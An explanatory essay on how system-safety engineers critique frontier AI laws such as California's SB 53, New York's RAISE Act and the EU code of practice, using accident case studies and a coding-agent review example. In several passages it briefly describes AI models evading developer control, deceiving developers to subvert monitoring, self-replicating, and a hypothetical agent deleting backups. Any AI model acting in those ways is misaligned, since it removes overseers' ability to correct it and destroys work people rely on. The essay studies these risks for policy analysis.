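# System-Safety Engineering Critiques of Frontier AI Legislation

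## What system safety engineers mean by safety

System safety is the branch of engineering that finds and controls hazards in a whole system, from first concept to disposal. It grew out of American missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers now apply it to aircraft, cars, chemical plants and medical devices. Some of them have recently turned to artificial intelligence, and they criticise the laws that governments are writing for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53, mostly require developers to test their models, publish a safety framework and report incidents. The engineers object that most of these requirements produce evidence about models, whereas safety is a property of the whole system in which a model works.

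### The basic terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions about medicines. The *model* is the trained AI component behind the chatbot (its weights), considered apart from any use. The *deployed system* also includes the website's software, the leaflets that the chatbot looks up, the customers, the pharmacist who handles difficult questions, and the procedure for replacing leaflets when manufacturers revise them. A *loss* is an outcome that those affected regard as unacceptable, here the poisoning of a customer. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when surrounding conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that a customer's screen shows a dose too high for the person about to take it. The customer might avoid harm by reading the packet or ringing a doctor, but the pharmacy cannot control whether that happens.

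This notion of hazard comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT whose work most of the critics draw on. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology explains that it is appealing because it covers only states the system should never be in and leaves designers free to choose how to design them out. Leveson defines loss broadly. In the slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, she counts pollution, failed missions, leaked information and damage to a company's reputation, and includes losses that someone causes on purpose.

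*Reliability* is the probability that a component will behave as its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Suppose the pharmacy's specification is that the chatbot quotes the adult dose from the leaflet, and it always does. The chatbot is perfectly reliable, but a parent asking on behalf of a three-year-old still gets the adult dose, because nobody designed the page to ask who the medicine is for. Now suppose a worse model misquotes one dose in fifty, but ordinary software checks each figure against the leaflet for the patient's age and sends any mismatch to the pharmacist. This second system is safer even though its model is less reliable. Dobbe's first of seven lessons from Leveson's work is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

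*Safety* describes how well a whole system avoids hazardous states with the people and surroundings it actually has. Engineers call it an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* gives the example of a spacecraft valve. An engineer can state the valve's reliability by examining it alone, but a statement about its safety is meaningless until the engineer knows what it connects to. Reliability and safety can conflict. Shutting a system down may be the safest option, but the system then no longer performs its function. A tank built to withstand much higher pressure will rupture less often, but a rupture may do more damage.

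### From missile silos to a theory of control

The US Air Force learned this from accidents with its early missiles. When contractors developed the Atlas and Titan in the 1950s, each engineer answered for his own component and nobody had specific responsibility for the safety of the whole. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos during tests. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) quotes an Air Force handbook on one silo accident. The designers of the silo's lift had chosen counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing. They had not considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower it, still full of fuel. The first time a crew tried this, the drive held until the last five feet. Then the missile fell, and the accident widened the silo from 40 feet across to about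 100.

The Air Force was used to blaming pilots for its accidents, but missiles had no pilots. It issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contracts required a formal system safety programme. A military standard followed in 1969. NASA adopted the approach after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and hired many of the same companies and engineers.

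Civil nuclear engineers developed their own methods over the same years. They relied on defence in depth, which places several independent barriers between a disturbance and the public, and on designs that changed slowly enough for experience to accumulate. Leveson points out that the very low accident probabilities calculated for such plants depend on the barriers failing independently, an assumption that no longer holds when software replaces physical devices. Missile and space engineers could not wait for experience because they were building unfamiliar machines with little opportunity to test them, so they had to look for accidents that had not yet happened. Developers of frontier AI are closer to that position than to the nuclear one.

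The early tools of system safety nevertheless looked mainly for broken parts. A fault tree works backwards from an accident through the failures that could combine to cause it. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that such chains of events explain too little. One of her examples is the American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. The computer took this to mean a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Pilot error is one explanation for the entry. Others are that the pilot's chart labelled the beacon R while the computer needed the full name, that the computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, and that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers.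 Leveson lists seven explanations, each sufficient to link the pilot's request to his typing R. The choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the accident.

Her alternative to event chains, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. To avoid losses, a system must stay within safety constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Controllers, which may be people or software, issue commands that keep the process within these constraints. They choose commands using a process model, which is their current picture of what they control, and they update it with feedback. Losses happen when this arrangement fails to enforce the constraints, whether or not anything has broken.

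An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw even though its software did what its designers had intended. The manufacturer had sensibly fitted software that blocked the engines' thrust reversers in flight. When the aircraft landed, it hydroplaned, which along with other factors produced feedback that it was still airborne. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust, but the software's process model still had the aircraft in flight, so it blocked the command. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The hazard, too little deceleration after landing, arose because the two controllers, the pilots and the software, had conflicting models of whether the aircraft was on the ground.

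Control in this sense extends to maintenance schedules, management decisions, regulators and courts. Leveson's 2004 account of the 1984 Bhopal disaster starts with years of cost-cutting at the chemical plant, where managers stopped refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. The release began after a worker left out a disk while washing pipes, but in her view some other slip would otherwise have set it off. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) accordingly defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. The safety analysis of a machine therefore includes organisational matters such as staffing and reporting lines. STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, applies the same reasoning before an accident happens.

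Some safety engineers who do not use STAMP also argue for looking beyond broken parts. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on their work with aircraft software and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure to check the software against its requirements. They write that the problems have always been in the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow failed, but the design had not dealt with the hazard that a single faulty sensor could create.

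### What "safety" means in AI work

AI researchers use "safety" for a wider and looser set of concerns than system safety engineers do. Bloomfield and Rushby call it an umbrella term and keep to the classical usage, in which safety means avoiding harm a system may do to its environment and security means avoiding harm the environment may do to the system. The closest thing to an official definition in AI is in the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced for governments in January 2025. The report defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and gives dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings as examples.

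Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to the emphasis on outputs but sees room for context in the examples, since the consequences of a malfunction depend on the setting. The same glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or content filters, which leaves out the user. Under these definitions, the pharmacy's first chatbot is hard to fault. The adult dose it quoted was correct and became dangerous only because of who was going to take it.

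"Safety" is also commonly used for two narrower kinds of work. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, and dangerous capabilities research measures whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers conflate both with safety. A system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still harm people, and an engineer has to guard against that too.

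John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York offer a more neutral vocabulary in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Developers of general-purpose models practise upstream safety, which treats risk as an aspect of capability. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. From the downstream perspective, the capability levels in developers' frameworks are not yet hazards. One of Google DeepMind's levels at the time was a model's ability to acquire resources and run additional copies of itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli note that this could enable many kinds of harm, or could be benign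 if the copies only drew cats.

The upstream usage is reasonable, though, because a general-purpose model has no single environment for an engineer to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the traditional approach difficult to apply. Some of the losses that most worry governments could also arise from almost any deployment of a sufficiently capable model. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring staff. In such cases, measuring what the model can do gives information that a study of one well-run deployment would miss.

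### Who the critics are, and what they were criticising

Most of these engineers did not set out to criticise a statute. Dobbe, who studies AI as a combination of technology, people and institutions, wrote a brief in response to the International AI Safety Report. Dobbe mainly argues that the field has mistaken the reliability of models for safety, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe also comments on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, then in draft, and directly criticises one law, the EU's AI Act, arguing that its product safety standards are too technical to be sufficient.

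Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, criticise developers' frameworks and the military use of general-purpose models. They contend that AI companies have borrowed the terms of safety engineering while deciding for themselves how much risk is tolerable, which should be decided through democratic deliberation. McDermid and colleagues, of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, also write about developers' frameworks and are the most conciliatory of the group. They want developers' test results to inform the analysis of particular uses.

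Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their early 2025 paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, examined developers' frameworks and companies' commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and found the system boundaries too narrow and the assurance methods weak. Later that year, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they told policymakers to target "the deployed system and its application context", but did not name any law.

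Of these critics, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) address the legislation most directly. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they apply system safety methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software, and argue that developers should add hazard analysis of the whole system to their tests of models. They say that SB 53 and the EU code both treat loss of control over AI as a risk to be managed, but that neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

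Carlucci and colleagues also disagree with some of the others about which losses matter. One of the two losses they concentrate on is the loss of human control over a company's infrastructure and code. Bloomfield and Rushby regarded an AI takeover as a remote threat and a distraction from the failures of merely "fairly good" systems, and Khlaaf and West call existential risks speculative. System safety doesn't settle this disagreement, because its practitioners take the list of losses from the people with a stake in the system. The argument that hazards arise from whole systems holds for either list.

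Part of the critique therefore applies to the laws only by inference. Dobbe's brief, the York paper, Khlaaf and West's paper and *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* all appeared between January and April 2025, and California's legislature did not pass SB 53 until that September. The inference is direct where a statute relies on the developer's own framework, because if the framework doesn't cover the deployed system and the law requires nothing further, the law doesn't cover it either. It is less direct where a statute adds duties that the voluntary frameworks of early 2025 did not contain.

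## What frontier AI laws ask developers to show

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of the most capable AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for the same companies. The three state laws require a large developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it. The EU code also requires a developer to justify its conclusion that the risks from a model are acceptable. None of the four requires anyone to show that a particular deployed system is safe, such as a pharmacy's chatbot together with its leaflets, customers and pharmacist.

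### Where the laws stand

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely tracks SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027.

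Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three similar laws now in place as a de facto national standard, since developers operate in these states and nationwide.

Federal law could still displace all three state laws. A push to replace state AI laws with federal rules was under way when Hochul signed the first version of RAISE, and the issue was still under debate when Pozza, Scott and White (2026) described the final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Agencies in California and New York may also accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting regime in place of their state's own. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July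 2026 despite the debate, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may comply with the Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them.

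### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published the first developer safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company defined levels of dangerous capability and promised to test its models for them and to strengthen its safeguards as models reached them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, more companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks.

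The California Legislature based its law on these documents. It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended RAISE, contains the same finding in almost the same words.

Company practice also overlapped with the European code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. The code now also influences guidance for companies. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws primarily on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and a survey of company policies.

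Khlaaf and West's complaint that companies decide how much risk is tolerable now applies to the state laws. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines its capability thresholds, but the law sets no thresholds and no limit on the risk that may remain after safeguards. If the developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Precise commitments therefore expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones. New York's legislators tightened the wording slightly by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

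One argument for this arrangement is that developers know their models better than any state agency does, and that rules written by legislators might soon be out of date. The California Legislature also said that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The engineers' objection that a published framework does not prove safety therefore applies mainly to people who treat the framework as proof.

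### The duties in order

Suppose a large company trains the model that the pharmacy's chatbot will later use. Whether the laws apply to the company depends on how much computing it used and on its revenue. In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Most of the duties fall only on large developers. The model's purpose doesn't affect whether the laws apply, so neither the pharmacy nor the firm that built its website has duties under them.

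Using computing power and revenue as triggers has a practical advantage. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These measures largely meet both criteria, whereas nobody can know before training how every customer will use a general-purpose model.

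The company then writes its framework, for which SB 53 lists ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security, governance and incident response. The framework is public, and the attorney general can check the company's conduct against it. The company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

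To set thresholds, the developer starts from the statute's definition of catastrophic risk and works out which abilities could bring such a catastrophe about. In California and New York, the risk must be that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

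- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes many accidents that a safety engineer would want to prevent. Suppose the staff of an electricity grid follow a model's mistaken advice and destroy $2 billion of equipment. The accident falls outside the definition despite its cost, because the staff were supervising the model, it committed no crime, and it evaded nobody's control. The EU code is broader. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of the same four kinds, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. But the code covers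 only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Developers run evaluations, often with tools attached to the model, to gather evidence on whether it has reached a threshold. The state laws leave the choice of tests to the developer, while the EU code is much more specific. Its examples range from question sets to human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, and must test it with tools and software that match those they expect customers to add. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

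If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filtering its inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or releasing it first to vetted users. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer reviews whether these safeguards are adequate when it decides whether to release the model. The Act does not specify what the developer must do if they are inadequate, whereas the EU code allows a signatory to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that users might get round.

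At release, every frontier developer must publish a short report listing the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can meet these requirements with the system cards they already publish. The pharmacy would probably care most about the intended uses and restrictions, but the Act does not require the developer to give evidence for either.

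After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

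If the pharmacy's chatbot gave a parent the adult dose and the child died, the developer would have nothing to report under these definitions. A signatory to the EU code would have ten days to report a death after learning that its model's involvement had led to it. It would later have to supply a root cause analysis describing the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. In the pharmacy's case, this could miss the main cause, a mistake in the design of the page. But the code also requires an account of the chain of events that led to the incident, and a thorough investigator could record the mistake there.

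Illinois also requires annual audits by independent third parties from 1 January 2028, which California and New York do not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a move from transparency to verification, because the state will no longer rely solely on developers' documents and self-reported compliance. Auditors could discover that a company has stopped following its framework, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to learn. But if they check the company only against that framework, they will not find a hazard that the framework left out.

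Each duty leaves a safety engineer with questions about the deployed system.

| Duty | What it attaches to | What a safety engineer would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Company | Whether it covers hazards that arise in customers' systems |
| Set capability thresholds | Model | Which uses turn an ability into a hazard |
| Evaluate the model | Model, with expected tools under the EU code | How it performs with real users, procedures and time pressure |
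| Apply safeguards | Model and the developer's own service | Whether they still work after a customer changes the surrounding software |
| Protect unreleased weights | Company | Whether several protections share one weakness |
| Publish a report at release | Model | What evidence supports the stated uses and restrictions |
| Assess risk from internal use | Use inside the company | Whether staff could stop a harmful action in time |
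| Set up internal governance | Company | Whether the people responsible get the information they need |
| Report incidents | Use | How often accidents nearly happen, under the state laws |
| Undergo annual audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Company | Whether the framework omits a hazard |

### Duties that reach past the model

Several of these duties cover more than the model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must send a summary of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it notifies the agency in writing. In New York, the regulator must agree to a different schedule. When a developer uses its own models, it is also the operator and controls the software, permissions,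 staff and procedures around them. Internal use is therefore the deployment it is best placed to analyse as a whole system, although SB 53 does not require a particular method.

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 add what Leveson would call feedback. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Each quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. These employees may know that a safeguard has stopped working before any regulator does.

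The EU code goes much further on governance than the state laws. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance practices but does not specify any roles. New York's registration form must name the company's larger owners and three contacts, but the contacts are there to answer the regulator's questions. The EU code calls for the company to divide responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance. In its model arrangement, the executive in charge of monitoring risk does not also run research or product development. Management must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These provisions come close to Leveson's view that an analysis of a machine's safety should include management.

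The European Commission's code also takes some account of the setting in which people use a model. It applies to models "and not AI systems", but under its recitals, assessments should include the software around a model as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. Before release, the provider must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The provider must update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously weakened the justification, such as a material change in how customers use the model or build it into their products, or a near miss, meaning an incident that could have happened but did not.

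The list of conditions resembles what engineers call operating limits, except that only the provider has duties under it. The provider must keep a description of how others have integrated the model, but only as far as it knows. The pharmacy could stop sending difficult questions to its pharmacist without telling the provider, and the provider's justification would not change.

### What the critics say about the texts themselves

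The texts support Carlucci and colleagues' criticism that definitions of loss of control are incomplete. SB 53 refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but does not define control. The EU code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Carlucci and colleagues instead ask whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations and deployment processes, in time to prevent serious harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's backups and engineers shut it down an hour later. On a narrow reading of the EU definition, the engineers never lost control because the shutdown worked, even though they could no longer reverse what the agent had done.

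Carlucci and colleagues also note that current rules do not generally require developers to report figures on how well their controls keep working, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention. A framework could therefore still describe a developer's controls accurately while human reviewers fall behind a growing volume of AI-written code. This criticism fits the state laws better than the EU code. Signatories to the code must test whether their safeguards work and whether users have bypassed them, and must estimate the chance that the safeguards will become less effective, but they do not have to report regularly on the performance of the staff who operate the safeguards.

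Dobbe's complaint that product safety standards are too technical is about the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, not the code, which was still a draft at the time. The position that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron applies more directly to the code, because it casts doubt on the code's central requirement. A provider has to justify accepting a model's risks before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report that Dobbe was responding to, also chaired one of the working groups behind the code.

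The final code is less narrowly technical than this criticism might suggest, since it covers responsibilities, resources and workplace culture. But its usual test of acceptability still starts from the model. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define tiers in terms of model capabilities. Additional measures, such as risk estimates, are optional.

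## Why tests of a model do not settle the safety of a system

The engineers' objection to relying on tests of models amounts to an argument in three steps:

1. Whether a deployed system is safe depends on how its parts interact with one another, with the people who use it and with its surroundings.
2. A test of a model fixes most of these interactions in advance or leaves them out.
3. A test result therefore supports a claim about a deployed system's safety only in combination with assumptions about how people will use the model.

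The argument that tests of a model do not settle the safety of a system would hold even if the tests were perfect, so it is separate from complaints about particular methods such as red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. It is weakest for dangers that depend little on the setting in which a model is used, such as the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

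### A spacecraft whose parts worked

The clearest evidence that safety depends on interactions comes from accidents in which the parts met their specifications. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999. Its signal stopped on schedule as it turned to enter the atmosphere, and never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traced the probable cause to the landing legs, their sensors and the software that controlled the descent engines.

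Each leg carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, which typically set off a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two positive readings, so the software would record a touchdown while the lander was still hanging from its parachute.

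The software did not act on this record until the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres above the surface. It then checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so every sensor passed. But the software had no instruction to erase the old record, so it would have stopped the engines immediately. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles an hour).

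The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one. Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a chamber that reproduced Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one false signal lasted long enough to have stopped the engines.

Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* calls the loss a component interaction accident, one that arises from how parts affect each other and may involve no failed part. In engineering, a part fails when it does not meet its requirements. The sensors were known to produce the false signal, and the software stopped the engines in response to a touchdown signal, as specified.

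The findings of JPL's board complicate this account. The board refers to software errors, and the requirements for the whole spacecraft contained a rule that would have prevented the shutdown. It prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. When engineers wrote the software specification, they carried over the other requirements for detecting touchdown but omitted this one. The software therefore met its own specification but broke a rule of the larger system. Leveson's description is accurate if "specified" refers to the document the programmers worked from. The testers used the same document, so they had no reason to look for the problem.

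Better testing might still have saved the lander. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again. The board thought that repeating the test might have exposed the fault. But that test covered the legs, wiring, sensors and software operating together. The software would have passed further tests against its incomplete specification.

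In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined five spacecraft accidents and found that in most cases the components had operated according to their specifications. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, for example, the main guidance computer and its backup both shut down, as their designers intended, when they encountered the same unexpected value. Her findings show that checking each part against its specification can miss the cause of a disaster, but they do not show how common such accidents are in general, because she chose accidents that involved software.

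A system's safety also depends on how it interacts with its surroundings. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident. According to Leveson's book, investigators thought that at a lower speed and in deeper water, people on the *Herald*'s car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them. The earlier voyage was in effect a test of sailing with open doors, but its result did not carry over to the *Herald*'s voyage.

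### Reliable parts and safe systems

Leveson holds that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The Mars Polar Lander illustrates that it is not sufficient. Leveson adds that whole systems can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a chemical plant can manufacture its product very reliably while releasing poison into the surrounding area.

Dobbe's AI example is facial recognition. These systems have become more accurate, and greater accuracy does more harm when the user wants to marginalise a group of people. Unlike in the lander example, the harm is deliberate, and some readers will see it as a question of politics more than engineering. But it supports the same point about tests, because the model's accuracy score would be the same if the user meant well.

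Dobbe argues that a system can be safe without being highly reliable, and gives the example of AI models that predict the weather for aviation. Wrong predictions may cost money, but they are usually acceptable because airlines can update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Similarly, Leveson points out that operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable, yet they have sometimes prevented an accident because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to the accident by following their training.

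Reliability still matters in these examples. An aircraft can tolerate a poor forecast only because its instruments and pilots are dependable. McDermid and colleagues therefore list highly dependable components among the requirements of a safe design, along with backups that work in different ways. Any one component can be unreliable if the rest of the system can catch its errors, but the designers have to know which components those are.

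### What a test of a model fixes or leaves out

Testers could ask the pharmacy's chatbot a thousand questions about doses and compare its answers with the leaflets. They would also decide, when writing the questions, who is asking and how much that person reveals. If every question states the patient's age, the chatbot could score 100% and still give a parent the adult dose for their child, because real customers often leave the age out.

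Customers also behave in ways that developers do not expect. An essay on AI risk management published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the example of people who hold very long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken a model's safety training. A test of short exchanges would not detect this. The essay compares chatbot developers to car makers, who have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where the owner's contract prohibits it.

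Some interactions take months to develop. Dobbe describes police forces that use a model to predict where crimes will happen. Developers can correct a statistical bias in its predictions before release, but officers still decide whom to arrest, and they make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. If developers then retrain the model on the arrest records, the bias returns. A test on the day of release could still have correctly shown that the model was fair by the chosen measure.

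A general-purpose model also ends up in more systems than anyone could test. Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that the number of possible applications makes the safety of such a model intractable to evaluate unless someone first defines its operating limits. Car engineers face a much smaller version of this problem when they analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into, as one of their standards allows. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on an electric motor analysed this way, found it difficult in practice because a car maker might fit one motor to each wheel, a single motor to the rear axle, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car would have been.

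Even an error rate depends on the test conditions. Khlaaf notes that software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. The lander's software would have stopped the engines early every time a leg produced a long enough false signal. AI models' outputs vary more than this, but how often a model goes wrong still depends on the tasks people give it. A coding agent that makes a harmful mistake in 1% of test tasks might do so far more often on an old, undocumented program.

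Model tests omit most interactions, but some omit many fewer than others. Human uplift studies, which are among the EU code's examples, capture part of the interaction between a person and a model. Tests with the tools customers are expected to use capture part of the interaction with other software. As testers include more of the setting, however, they come closer to testing one particular deployed system, and their results apply less to other systems.

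### The same result in different systems

Leveson illustrates the role of assumptions with a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop the car in so short a distance. Their reliability describes how they perform under the conditions their designers assumed, but the car's safety also depends on how closely people follow one another.

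McDermid and colleagues observe that engineers in other fields may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while testers evaluating AI models can often get past their safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. They say that whether such a high rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. Tricking a chatbot that can only look up a shop's opening hours may embarrass the shop, but the same trick could be fatal if the model controls a hospital's drug pumps.

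A system can become less safe even when its model does better on tests. In an invented example, a company uses a coding agent to change its software. The agent puts a harmful defect in 1% of its changes, and a human reviewer catches 95% of these defects. In 10,000 changes, the agent produces 100 defects and the reviewer misses 5. The company then buys a better agent, which puts a harmful defect in 0.1% of its changes. After months of finding almost nothing wrong, the reviewer trusts the agent and catches only 30% of its defects. In 10,000 changes, the new agent produces 10 defects and the reviewer misses 7.

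| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of changes with a harmful defect | 1% | 0.1% |
| Defects produced | 100 | 10 |
| Share of defects the reviewer catches | 95% | 30% |
| Defects that get through | 5 | 7 |

The number of defects that get through is the number of changes times the agent's error rate times the share of defects that the reviewer misses. A test of the model measures only the error rate. Here it fell to a tenth of its old value, so the company is worse off only if the reviewer's miss rate rises more than tenfold, from 5% to over 50%. If the reviewer still caught 80%, only 2 defects would get through and the new agent would be a clear improvement. An agent with an error rate below 0.05% would do better without any review than the old agent did with it, provided that it made as few errors in use as in the test. A large enough gain in reliability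 can therefore outweigh almost any change in human behaviour, but the company can't tell whether its gain is large enough without knowing how the rest of the system performed before.

The reviewer's catch rate could also fall even if the reviewer tries just as hard. A better agent probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the defects that remain may be harder to spot. The company may also request more changes. If it requested 100,000 from the new agent instead of 10,000, a reviewer who still caught 95% of defects would miss 5, the same number as before.

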